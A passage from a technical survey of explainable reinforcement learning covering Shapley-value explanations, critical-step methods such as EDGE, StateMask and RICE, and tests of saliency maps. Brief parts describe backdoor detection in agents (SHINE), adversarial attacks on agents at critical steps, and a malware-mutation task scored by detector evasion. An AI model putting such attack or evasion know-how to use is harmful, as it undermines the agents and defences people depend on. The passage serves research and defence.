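In 2023, Beechey and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small grid in which the best move is always north. The agent's position has two features, x (the column) and y (the row). States 1 and 2 are in the bottom row, two steps from the goal, and have a value of 8. States 3 and 4 are in the row above and have a value of 9. In state 1, an observer who knows neither coordinate expects 8.5. An observer who knows only x also expects 8.5, because state 3 is in the same column. Learning y lowers both estimates by 0.5,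 to 8, so the Shapley value of y is −0.5. Yet the agent would go north and earn 8 whether or not it knew y, so y contributes nothing to its performance.

Shapley values computed on the value function can also give no credit to inputs that matter. An agent plays noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent and always draws, which gives a return of zero. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent has to block. The value function predicts zero for every position, so every square gets a Shapley value of zero. SVERL's outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might lose by failing to block.

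Shapley values for the policy are also a poor guide to performance. In another grid, x contributed more than y to the probability of the best move in one state, but the two contributed equally to the return. Knowing x also made the worst move more likely, which cancelled the benefit.

Beechey and colleagues' version of the code-breaking game Mastermind shows how all three kinds of score can be useful. The agent has to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It first guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, so the code is AB or BA. This clue gets large positive scores for behaviour and outcome, because the agent needs it to choose a sensible next guess. Its prediction score is strongly negative, because it leaves two possible codes, whereas learning that no letter was right would have left only BB.

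### The cost, and how FastSVERL reduces it

Each extra feature doubles the number of groups in the formula. Four features give 16 groups, the 16 squares of a small Minesweeper board give 65,536, and 36 features give about 69 billion. For each group, the characteristic function averages over the agent's states, so the number of calculations for one explanation is on the order of 2ⁿ times the number of states, where n is the number of features. Rachum and colleagues put the limit for exact calculation at about 20 features.

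Ordinary sampling reduces the computation by averaging over random groups instead of all of them, but it has to start again for every state and whenever the policy changes. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train neural networks to produce the scores, a method they call FastSVERL.

One network, the characteristic model, learns v. In each training step, the program takes a state the agent has visited and masks a random group of features with a value that never occurs in the game. The network then predicts the probability of an action in the original state. Because the masked features are hidden, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average over all states with the same visible features, which is the conditional characteristic function. When both items on the road sign are masked, the probability of turning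 right is 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half, so the network learns to predict 0.5.

Another network, the Shapley model, takes a state and an action and outputs the scores of all n features at once. Beechey and Şimşek train it on random groups C of features, so that the scores of the features in C add up as nearly as possible to v(C) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the output when no feature is known. If the features interact, no set of scores can fit every group exactly, but the Shapley values fit best when groups of different sizes are given the right weights. KernelSHAP relies on the same fact but fits new scores for each state.

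The network's scores may not add up to the required total, so a final correction divides the difference equally among the features. If the two items on the road sign came out at 0.23 and 0.25 instead of 0.25 each, the correction would add 0.01 to both, giving 0.24 and 0.26. These add up to the required 0.5, but each score is still off by 0.01.

Outcomes are harder to explain because v is now a return, and exact calculation would require solving a separate learning problem for every state and every group of features. FastSVERL instead trains one value network that takes the state to be explained and the known features as extra inputs.

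All of this requires states that the current policy visits. If collecting new ones is impractical, FastSVERL can use records from earlier in training, when the agent followed a different policy. It weights each recorded step by the probability of the action under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the current policy would take the action 90% of the time and the old policy 30%, the step gets a weight of three. In a test on a small version of Mastermind, this reduced the error of the characteristic model, but fresh data still gave better results. This is to be expected because the weights correct for the choice of action but only roughly for which states the agent reaches.

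Beechey and Şimşek also trained the explanation networks alongside an agent that was still learning. If they updated the networks once or twice per agent update, the error rose sharply when the agent suddenly improved. With 10 or 50 updates, it stayed fairly low.

Most of the experiments use Mastermind, where longer codes and more guesses make the problem larger. The last two columns give the Shapley models' final training losses for games too large for exact calculation.

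| Version of Mastermind | Features | States | Exact values available | Loss, behaviour | Loss, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 222 | 8 | 53 | All three kinds | – | – |
| 333 | 15 | Over 100,000 | Behaviour and prediction | – | – |
| 443 | 24 | At least 43 million | None | 0.0013 | 0.16 |
| 453 | 30 | At least 3.5 billion | None | 0.0010 | 0.63 |
| 463 | 36 | At least 280 billion | None | 0.0019 | 0.76 |

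In the smallest game, the mean squared errors of the behaviour characteristic, the outcome characteristic and the outcome scores all fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a root mean squared error of 0.1, which would be serious for a score of 0.25. Errors also accumulated, so a Shapley model trained on an approximate characteristic model did worse than one trained on exact values.

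The number of training updates hardly changed between the three largest games. In a separate test on grids, it grew with the number of states but very little with the number of features. FastSVERL therefore seems to avoid the doubling, but its accuracy in large games is unknown, because a low loss for the Shapley model means only that it is consistent with the characteristic model, which may be wrong. The outcome losses are another reason for caution. Some of the difference is a matter of scale, since returns vary more than probabilities, but the outcome loss also rose almost fivefold from the smallest of the three games to the largest.

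A simpler variant drops the characteristic model. Whenever the Shapley model needs a value of v(C), the program picks one random state that matches the known features and uses the agent's action probability there. Each value is very noisy, but the noise averages out over training. For behaviour scores in the 222 game, the variant halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact values of v.

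### Objections

Kumar and colleagues doubt that axioms for dividing payoffs suit explanations. They object mainly to linearity, in the form that game theorists call additivity. They quote a textbook's description of it as "mathematically convenient", and point out that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. Without this axiom, many other rules would be possible, including one that gives irrelevant features no credit and splits the credit equally among the others.

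Beechey and colleagues try to give the axiom a meaning for agents. In their interpretation, if an agent follows one policy with probability α and another the rest of the time, a feature's score should be the same mixture of its scores for the two policies. This is sensible, but it doesn't quite hold for SVERL's own scores, because mixing two policies also changes which states the agent visits, and the characteristic function depends on those visits. The axiom holds only if one mixes the two characteristic functions directly.

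Other critics compare Shapley values with logical explanations, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features that guarantees the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and non-zero for irrelevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs.

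A small example suggests that the disagreement is partly about which question Shapley values should answer. A car brakes unless the light is green and the road is clear, and all four combinations of light and road are equally common. In one case, the light is green but a pedestrian is in the road, so the car brakes. The pedestrian alone guarantees this, so the light is irrelevant by the critics' definition. But the car brakes 75% of the time overall and only 50% when the light is green, so the light's Shapley value is negative, at −0.125. The pedestrian's is 0.375. The light's score is misleading as an answer to which facts forced the car to brake, but correct as an answer to which facts made braking more or less likely. The proofs do show that a score of zero doesn't guarantee that a feature is irrelevant.

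The scores also depend on the baseline, which is the average output when no feature is known. Kumar and colleagues object that this average may not describe any situation a person would consider as the alternative. In the road-sign example, the baseline is a car that turns right half the time and has an expected return of 8.5, and neither is true at any junction. Using averages also means that two features with equal values can get different scores. If a model adds two features that both equal 2, but their averages are 1.5 and 1.9, the scores are 0.5 and 0.1. Some researchers saw this as a breach of symmetry, but Janzing and colleagues reply that the feature further from its average does contribute more to an unusual output. That is right if the question is why the output differs from its average, but a user may have a different comparison in mind. SVERL specifies its baseline, whereas Beechey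 and colleagues criticize earlier work on policies with random actions for leaving it unclear.

People also can't tell from a large score what to change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that computes 2 − (x − 1)², with an average output of 0. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible result, 2, and x has a score of +2. Any change to x would lower the result, even though the positive score might suggest that a larger x would raise it.

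Beechey and colleagues accept that Shapley values do not reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning, and say that users should test any interpretation they base on the scores. In Minesweeper, they noticed that unopened squares hiding mines had negative outcome scores. They suspected that seeing such a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it. They then calculated each square's contribution to the probability of opening that same square, and the results supported this suspicion.

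Beechey and colleagues' own work shows the risk of skipping this step. In 2023, they reported that a simulated taxi's y coordinate contributed much more to its performance than its x coordinate. They explained that knowing y stopped the taxi from trying to pick up its passenger in the wrong place. Two years later, they disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two scores. They had found a convincing explanation for the wrong scores by considering only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over.

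## Relevance across time: which moments decided the result

A Pong agent that misses the ball may have made its mistake a dozen frames earlier, when it moved the paddle the wrong way. A saliency map of the last frame shows which pixels affected the agent's final movement, but by then no movement could have saved the point. Adding up the maps of all the frames wouldn't identify the mistake either, because the agent may respond strongly to the ball in frames where its action makes no difference to the score.

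To find the decisive moments, researchers treat each time step of an episode as a feature and the final result as the output. HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips using the gap in value between the best and worst actions, and this gap can also be used to score time steps. But computing it requires access to the agent's value estimates, which may be wrong.

### Predicting the result from the whole episode

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE* (2021), describe their method as the first to explain a policy by the time steps that matter most to the final reward. It needs only recorded states, actions and rewards:

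1. Record many episodes and their final rewards.
2. Use a recurrent network to turn each step's state and action into a short list of numbers, and a small second network to summarise the episode.
3. Feed both into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs. It produces one number, f, for each step, based on how similar the steps are and how similar their episodes are.
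4. Predict the final reward y from a weighted sum, y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + noise, and train all the parts together.

The weights w are the importance scores. Guo and colleagues put them in the last layer because weights on the input, which many attention networks use, may not reflect how later layers use that input.

The basic version uses the same weights for every episode, so step 50 gets the same score even if the ball is approaching in one game and moving away in another. To explain a single game, Guo and colleagues add the steps that are highly correlated with the important ones in the Gaussian process. The scores still describe a model that predicts results, so they don't prove that another action would have changed the result.

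Guo and colleagues therefore test the scores by intervening. They take the longest unbroken run of top-ranked steps and replay the recorded actions up to its start. They then force random actions during the run and let the agent finish the game. If the run covers l of the episode's T steps and changes the reward by d, out of a maximum possible change d_max, the fidelity score is

log(l/T) − log(d/d_max)

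A lower score is better. If randomising 10 of 100 steps changes the reward by half the maximum, the score is −1.61 with natural logarithms. If the same change takes 20 steps, the score is −0.92. Later papers reverse the sign, so higher is better.

EDGE had the best fidelity in Pong and in two contests between simulated bodies, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend. Guo and colleagues also used the explanations to attack the agents by forcing random actions at the 30 steps that were most often critical in 2,000 won games. Attacks based on EDGE's explanations lowered the Pong agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 for the best alternative method. EDGE's lead was only about one point in one of the other games and two in the other.

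### Finding the actions that do not matter

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, approach the problem from the other side. They train a second network, the mask, to find steps at which the agent could act at random without affecting its total reward. At each step, the mask observes the state and either leaves the agent's action alone or replaces it with a random one. The mask learns by reinforcement learning, with the original agent as a fixed part of its environment. Its objective is to minimise

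|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected total reward. A mask that never intervened would achieve a perfect zero, so the researchers also require it to randomise a minimum share of the actions. A step's importance is the probability that the mask leaves the action alone.

In Pong, the mask can safely randomise the few steps after the agent returns the ball. A random movement just before the ball reaches the paddle would probably lose the point, so the mask learns not to randomise that step.

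Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on ten tasks, from cart-pole to StarCraft II and the card game DouDizhu. The masked agents' total reward differed from the originals' by 5.17% on average and 14.98% at most. StateMask scored higher on fidelity than EDGE and two methods based on value estimates. However, the fidelity test favours StateMask, because the test and the mask's training both randomise actions and measure the change in reward. Attacks on 10% of the steps lowered the Pong agent's win rate by 85 percentage points with StateMask and 63 with EDGE.

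Because the mask randomises many steps in the same episode, it can divide credit arbitrarily. Suppose a car can get home equally fast from either of two motorway exits. The mask can randomise the decision at one exit as long as the car can still use the other, so it may mark either decision as critical and the other as unimportant. Shapley values avoid this problem by averaging over all combinations. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask may also miss a helpful state and a harmful one whose effects on the final reward cancel out.

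### Using critical steps to improve training

If a few steps decide the result, a developer can focus on correcting the agent at those steps. Guo and colleagues replayed each lost game ten times with random actions at five critical steps, and stored the actions that turned a loss into a win in a table. Using this table raised the agents' win rates by 1.2 to 2.9 points. The StateMask team instead resumed training from the critical steps, and reported gains of 0.5 to 2.4 points in four games.

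Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, found that training only from critical states can make an agent overfit to them. They first simplified the mask's training. If random actions are never better on average than the agent's own, a masked agent can't outperform the original, so the mask can simply maximise the reward plus a small bonus for each randomised step. This reduced its training time by 16.8% on average. They then trained the agent further in rounds:

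1. With probability p, run the agent, find the most critical state of the episode and start from there. Otherwise, start from an ordinary opening state.
2. Continue training from that state, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. To measure unfamiliarity, a network tries to predict the output of a fixed random network. Its errors are largest in states it has rarely seen.

Setting p to 0.25 or 0.5 generally worked best. The table gives the average final reward on eight tasks, the first four of which use simulated robots. For malware mutation, the number is the percentage of attempts that evade a detector. Higher is better on every task.

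| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Critical starts only | RICE with random states | RICE with critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
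| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Malware mutation | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

The column for random states is the most informative comparison because it keeps everything in RICE except the explanation. On the four robot tasks, random states gave 86% to 94% of RICE's improvement, so the explanation contributed little. On the four applied tasks, they gave less than half, and in network defence they made the agent worse. Explanations therefore seem to help most on the applied tasks, although the malware results varied widely between runs.

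RICE requires a simulator that can restart from any chosen state and an agent that already visits most of the states a good policy would visit. Cheng and colleagues point out that a critical state may be useless for training if the agent already takes the best action there.

Much of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators. The 2025 survey by Cheng and colleagues reviews EDGE, StateMask and RICE. All three survey authors worked on StateMask and RICE, and one of them, Xinyu Xing, also worked on EDGE. Guo and Wu, who led the work on EDGE, also worked on StateMask.

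Later papers compare their methods with StateMask. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one language model picked the critical states and a second assigned rewards for further training. The agent improved more than it did with states chosen by StateMask. This shows that the language model's choices were more useful for setting rewards, but not that they mattered more to the original result. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends StateMask to several agents and reports a fidelity of 0.91 in Connect 4, against 0.78 for StateMask. It defines fidelity as how similarly the agents behave when the same critical states are masked, so these numbers aren't comparable with the earlier fidelity scores.

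Developers now also look for critical steps when they train language models to act as agents. *CARL* (2025) resamples the action in each state and measures how much the reward varies. More than half of the states had almost no effect on the outcome, while in about 10% the reward had a standard deviation above 0.4. *CARL* concentrates training on these high-variance states. *Apprentice* (2026), which studies agents that play games from images, counts how many consecutive wrong actions an expert could still recover from. A step is more critical when that number is lower, but a step from which even the expert can't recover gets a criticality of zero.

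The most useful moments for training depend on the agent's mistakes. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) defines critical states as those where changing the policy brings the largest gains. In a task where an agent fetches a key and opens a door, some of the early steps towards the key were critical because the agent's initial policy was imperfect. A better agent taking the same route could have different critical states.

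### Splitting a value into future rewards

An action value (Q) combines all the rewards an agent expects into one number, so it doesn't show when the agent expects them. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) change the network to output a separate expected reward for each of the next N steps, plus one for all later rewards combined. These outputs add up to the ordinary Q, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

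For example, suppose a game ends after three more steps and γ is 0.9. If the agent goes left, it expects a coin worth 2 on the second step and a coin worth 1 on the third. If it goes right, it expects a chest worth 3 on the third step. After discounting, the estimates are:

| Action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 2.61 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 2.43 | 2.43 |
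| Left minus right | 0 | +1.8 | −1.62 | +0.18 |

Both routes earn 3 points before discounting. The agent prefers the left route only because most of its reward comes sooner, which the totals alone would not show.

The network learns these numbers much as in Q-learning. Suppose the agent goes left, receives 0, and reaches a state whose estimates are 2, 0.9 and 0. The algorithm multiplies them by 0.9, which gives 1.8, 0.81 and 0. It then shifts each one a place later and puts the reward just received first. The new target is 0, 1.8 and 0.81, with nothing left over for later steps.

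Each part is a separate output, so it can have its own saliency map. A map for the 1.8 should highlight the nearer coin if the network bases that prediction on it, whereas a map for the total would combine the relevance of both coins. Towers and colleagues used Grad-CAM to draw such maps for a Breakout agent that predicted rewards up to 40 steps ahead. The predicted reward for the next step depended mostly on the ball, while the prediction for 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks.

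The second map, like any explanation of a value, may not explain why the agent chose an action. Comparing the forecasts for two actions removes the effects they share. In Seaquest, the forecast for firing immediately showed an earlier reward than the forecast for waiting, but the two were the same after that, apparently because the agent expected to fire a moment later anyway.

The separate rewards can't be recovered from an ordinary Q-value, so an existing agent needs retraining. Towers and colleagues retrained agents for three Atari games with little or no loss of performance. In one run, the retrained Breakout agent scored 399, compared with 387 for the original. The explanations describe the retrained agent, which may act differently from the original in some states.

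*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) extends the idea from rewards to other future outcomes. Its method predicts when each outcome is likely to occur, for the best action and for worse ones, so that a user can compare the actions.

### Which past observations the agent uses

An agent with memory relies on earlier observations as well as the current one. In an early attempt to measure this, Greydanus and colleagues shrank their Atari agents' memory vector by 1% and recorded how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, memory mattered most just before the ball reached the paddle. They called the results preliminary and warned that the policy might be most sensitive to any change at that moment. They could have helped test this by also shrinking the signal from the current frame by 1%. The test also can't show which earlier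 moment the agent remembered, because it shrinks the whole memory at once.

Newer methods trace gradients back through the memory to each earlier observation. In *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025) use the sizes of these gradients as weights to calculate how far back the agent looks on average. If observations one, two and three steps back have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the temporal range is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 steps.

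They checked the measure on tasks where the agent must repeat what it observed a known number of steps earlier, and the range grew with that number. They also rebuilt the agents' memories from only the most recent observations. Performance generally recovered once the agent had about as much history as the measure indicated. Because the range is an average, it can mislead. An agent that relies equally on the observations from 1 and 19 steps back has a range of 10, even though it ignores what happened 10 steps back. The cart-pole results are unclear because the paper gives one network's range as about 3 steps in one passage and about 10 in another.

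Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built pairs of games that differ only in whether the screen shows everything the agent needs. The agent doesn't need earlier frames when the screen shows everything, yet in all the games and with all seven types of memory tested, its value estimates were sensitive to frames from throughout the episode. The researchers also found that unfamiliar observations could disturb the agent's memory and affect its actions much later, a fault that a developer would miss by looking only at the current frame.

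### From the moment to the reason

EDGE and StateMask locate a critical moment but don't show why it was critical. Saulières reproduces an EDGE explanation of a lost Pong game, which is a row of frames with a yellow, orange or red bar below each to show its importance. The viewer has to work out what went wrong in the red frames. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 survey that this can be tiring, and they recommend describing the agent's strategy in words.

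Which moments matter most also depends on the result being explained. A moment that decides whether a car crashes may have little effect on how soon it arrives. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) criticises EDGE for measuring importance only for the final reward. The paper's own method can use other outcomes, but it requires knowledge of how the environment responds to each action.

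In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) come closer to giving a reason by showing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They select one promising episode, forbid the agent's original action at each state in turn, and let the agent continue from there. In a lunar-landing game, every alternative to the selected landing earned less reward. This supports the agent's choices, but it doesn't identify what in each state made them right. They also found the method less informative for fully trained agents, whose episodes are nearly all equally good.

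Guo and colleagues used EDGE to study why a runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass kept losing to a blocker that deliberately fell over. EDGE gave the highest importance to the steps in which the blocker fell. The researchers suspected that seeing the fall disrupted the runner's behavior. To test this, they hid the blocker from the runner at those steps. The runner's win rate rose by 35 percentage points, which supported their explanation.

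Feature relevance can automate part of this search. The survey describes SHINE, a method by Yuan and colleagues for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has planted to make an agent misbehave. SHINE first locates the states where the trigger is probably active, then looks for features that are important to the agent's decisions in all of them. Backdoors suit this method unusually well because a trigger has the same features each time, whereas lost games of Pong may have no such feature in common.

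## Tests of whether relevance scores match what the agent uses

The correct relevance scores for a trained network are unknown, so researchers check whether a saliency map has properties that correct scores should have. For example, a map that reflects what the network learned should change when researchers randomize the network's weights.

### Agreement with chess experts

The most obvious test is to compare the scores with the judgment of people who know the game. Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three players with Elo ratings above 2200, roughly master strength, marked the pieces that mattered for each move, and a piece counted as important if at least two of them marked it. SARFA's scores matched these choices with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen important piece would outscore a randomly chosen unimportant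 one 92% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. The figure was still 0.92 after Puri and colleagues removed one unimportant piece from each position.

This is good evidence that SARFA's maps are plausible, but Huber and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure fidelity. The puzzles use Stockfish, which searches ahead and rates positions by a heuristic. If Stockfish valued a piece for a reason no master would think of, a perfectly faithful map would score lower for highlighting it. Puri and colleagues also acknowledge that SARFA can't score empty squares, because it works by removing pieces. The dataset can't expose this limitation because the experts marked only pieces.

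The same limit applies to a study that Saulières describes, in which agents' saliency maps came to resemble human visual attention as training progressed.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues devised *sanity checks* for image classifiers. The checks replace the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and draw a new relevance map each time. This erases what the network learned, so the map should change a great deal. Some methods' maps hardly changed, so they could not have shown what the network had learned.

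Huber and colleagues ran these checks on five perturbation methods: occlusion, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, LIME and RISE. RISE hides many random combinations of areas and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the output is high. The tests used 1,000 states from each of four Atari games.

Most of the methods passed, but the blur method's maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer, which affects the decision most directly. To find the fault, they changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. The maps depended much more on the output layer when the formula scored only the change in the chosen action's value, instead of the squared changes in all actions' values. The fault was therefore in the formula, which supports Puri and colleagues' criticism of it.

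LIME did badly on one of the three similarity measures, which compares the edges in two maps. Huber and colleagues think this is probably harmless. LIME divides a frame into the same superpixels whatever the network's weights are, so the edges between them stay in place.

Failing a sanity check can rule a method out, but passing is only weak evidence that its relevance scores are right. A method that ranked the pixels in exactly the wrong order would still pass, because it would produce different maps for different weights.

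### Uncovering the most relevant pixels

An *insertion* test checks how a relevance map ranks pixels. It starts with a completely hidden frame, uncovers the pixels from most to least relevant, and records the agent's output as it goes. If the map is right, the output should recover early, giving a large area under the curve. A *deletion* test starts with the full frame and hides the most relevant pixels first, so the output should drop early. According to Cheng and colleagues, researchers commonly measure an explanation's fidelity by removing what it marks as critical and checking whether the agent's performance suffers.

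Suppose again that Q is 10 if the ball and the paddle are both visible and 4 otherwise, and that the frame also contains a score display and a wall. If a map ranks the ball and the paddle first, Q is 4, 4, 10, 10 and 10 as the number of visible parts rises from zero to four, an average of 7.6. If it ranks the score display and the wall first, Q stays at 4 until the last part appears, and the average is 5.2. The first map correctly gets the higher average. But the average depends only on the order of the relevance scores, so a map that gave the ball 5.9 and the paddle 0.1 would also get 7.6, although their Shapley values are 3 each.

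Huber and colleagues uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. They left out the deletion test because it is too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. Earlier work on classifiers had shown that the results depend heavily on what covers the hidden pixels, so they ran each test once with black and once with random noise. They used the Q-value to test whether a map highlights the pixels that matter for the value of the state, and the advantage to test whether it highlights those that matter for the choice of action.

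The table shows the best result for each combination, with the result of a random map in brackets.

| Game | State value, black | Advantage, black | State value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
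| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Random map 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | Random map 0.89 |

When hidden pixels were replaced with black, SARFA was best at finding what mattered for the choice of action in every game except Breakout, while occlusion and LIME were better than SARFA at finding what mattered for the state value. The maps that Huber and colleagues inspected fit this pattern. None of the SARFA maps highlighted the score display, but those from the other methods regularly did. The score indicates how well the game is going but is of little use in deciding which way to move.

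With noise, most of the differences shrank, and in two games no method beat a random map on the advantage. The reason seems to be a mismatch between the test and the methods. Occlusion had made its maps with black squares. After Huber and colleagues switched it to grey, its state-value result under noise in Ms. Pac-Man rose from 0.54 to 2.98, the highest of all, but its results under black fell to about the level of a random map. The same happened to SARFA when they switched it to blurring.

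A method can therefore come first or do no better than chance depending on whether the squares are black or filled with noise, even though Huber and colleagues tuned the methods' settings to do well with both. The results also varied greatly between states, with standard deviations often as large as the averages. Huber and colleagues conclude that developers should first decide whether they want to explain the state value or the choice of action, and which kind of perturbation is meaningful for their application.

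Later work has tried other replacements. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) applies both insertion and deletion tests to agents, and fills the hidden pixels with a reference value chosen for each environment. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists other choices that affect such tests, including how many pixels to change at once.

### XRL-Bench

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024), from the games company NetEase, was the first attempt at a standard set of tests. It compared methods on agents for six games. The state is a list of numbers in four of the games and an image in the other two.

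Two of the benchmark's measures hide features by setting them to zero and count how often the agent's decision stays the same. The decision should usually change if the hidden features are the most relevant, and stay the same if they are the least relevant. Two other measures add a little random noise to the features and record how much the output changes. The table gives the results for the cart-pole agent. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP approximate Shapley values using a network's internals.

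| Method | Decisions kept, top features hidden (lower is better) | Decisions kept, bottom features hidden (higher is better) | Output change, noise on top features (higher is better) | Output change, noise on bottom features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 |
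| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 |
| Blur method | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

TabularSHAP, the team's own method, trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the agent and computes Shapley values for the trees. Across the four games whose input is a list of numbers, it did best in seven of the eight comparisons that hide features. With noise, however, its ranking for the cart-pole agent seems reversed, because disturbing the features it ranked as unimportant changed the output more than disturbing the important ones. LIME came last when the top features were hidden but was close behind the leading methods with noise.

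Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's weaker results to the uncertainty that random noise introduces. A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of test measure responses to changes of different sizes. Setting the pole's angle to zero stands the pole upright, which can be a large change, whereas the noise is small. Gradients also measure the response to small changes, which would explain why gradient-based methods did well with noise.

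The benchmark's rankings are hard to interpret for two other reasons. Xiong and colleagues ranked the features both by the size of their scores and by their signed values, then kept whichever result was better. The blur method and SARFA, which they describe as giving only positive scores, could not benefit from this. In Pong, hiding the least relevant pixels left 15% to 17% of decisions unchanged for all five methods tested. This is about what guessing among the agent's six actions would give, and the measure hardly separates the methods.

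The benchmark also measures stability, meaning how little the scores change when the input changes slightly. On the cart-pole task, integrated gradients were the most stable and the blur method was the least stable. Stable scores don't necessarily reflect what the agent uses, since a method that always returned the same scores would be perfectly stable. Near a point where the agent switches actions, faithful scores might have to change sharply.

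The paper's most convincing evidence comes from a bot in NetEase's fighting game *Naraka: Bladepoint* that kept repeating a basic attack instead of following it with a special skill. TabularSHAP attributed this mainly to an input that marked the skill as unavailable. The developers traced the input to a programming error that made the game's interface fail to register that the bot was still on the ground after an attack. Once they fixed the error, the bots learned the combination, which confirmed TabularSHAP's attribution. However, this single case doesn't show how often the method is right.

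### Exact Shapley values and faithful ones

Papers on Shapley methods use "fidelity" to mean several different things. In *ReShap*, it means how well the readable policy reproduces the original agent's choices, which tests the imitation rather than the SHAP scores. The paper also includes one small check of the SHAP scores against a known answer. One of its Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout the recorded games, so no feature could have affected its choice in those games, and the SHAP scores were negligible.

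*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley benchmarks, uses "fidelity" to mean how accurately a fast approximation reproduces Shapley values under their own definition. It measures "faithfulness" separately, with insertion and deletion tests, and finds that faithfulness varies considerably with the choice of characteristic function.

Beechey and Şimşek prove that a FastSVERL network trained to the optimum of its objective gives the exact Shapley values for every state the agent visits, provided that the network is flexible enough to represent them. But even exact Shapley values may not match what the agent uses. For a car that uses only the direction on the road sign, exact conditional Shapley values still give half of the credit to the distance.

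A deletion test can't settle the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values either, because it also has to replace the inputs it hides. Each version of the test supports the scores that use the same replacement. With marginal replacement, hiding the direction at the first junction lowers the probability of turning right to 0.5, while hiding the distance changes nothing, which favours marginal Shapley values. With conditional replacement, the car turns right whichever input is hidden, so the two inputs look interchangeable, as they do in conditional Shapley values.

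### Frames the agent has never seen

Pixel tests and the maps they evaluate share a weakness, because both feed the network frames unlike any in its training, such as a screen that is black except for a ball. If the output drops sharply when the test hides the most relevant pixels, the agent may have lost information it needs, or it may be reacting to an unfamiliar image. Some of Huber and colleagues' agents gave large negative values to a fully hidden screen, which is why several results in their table are negative.

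This is as much a reason to discount a saliency map's good test results as its poor ones, and it also casts doubt on any map made by hiding pixels.

Hooker and colleagues addressed the problem for classifiers by removing the most relevant pixels from the images and retraining the network on what was left, so that it adapted to the gaps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that several methods did little better than a random ranking in this test. Later researchers found that filling the gaps with a fixed value could distort the results, which led to a test called ROAD that uses more realistic replacements.

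Retraining is less suitable for agents. A new agent that can't see the ball may learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead. Its success would show that the remaining pixels contained enough information, but not what the original agent used. Realistic replacements help more, but a frame can look realistic and still show a situation the game never produces. Beechey and colleagues make the same objection to marginal Shapley values.

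### Changing the game instead of the picture

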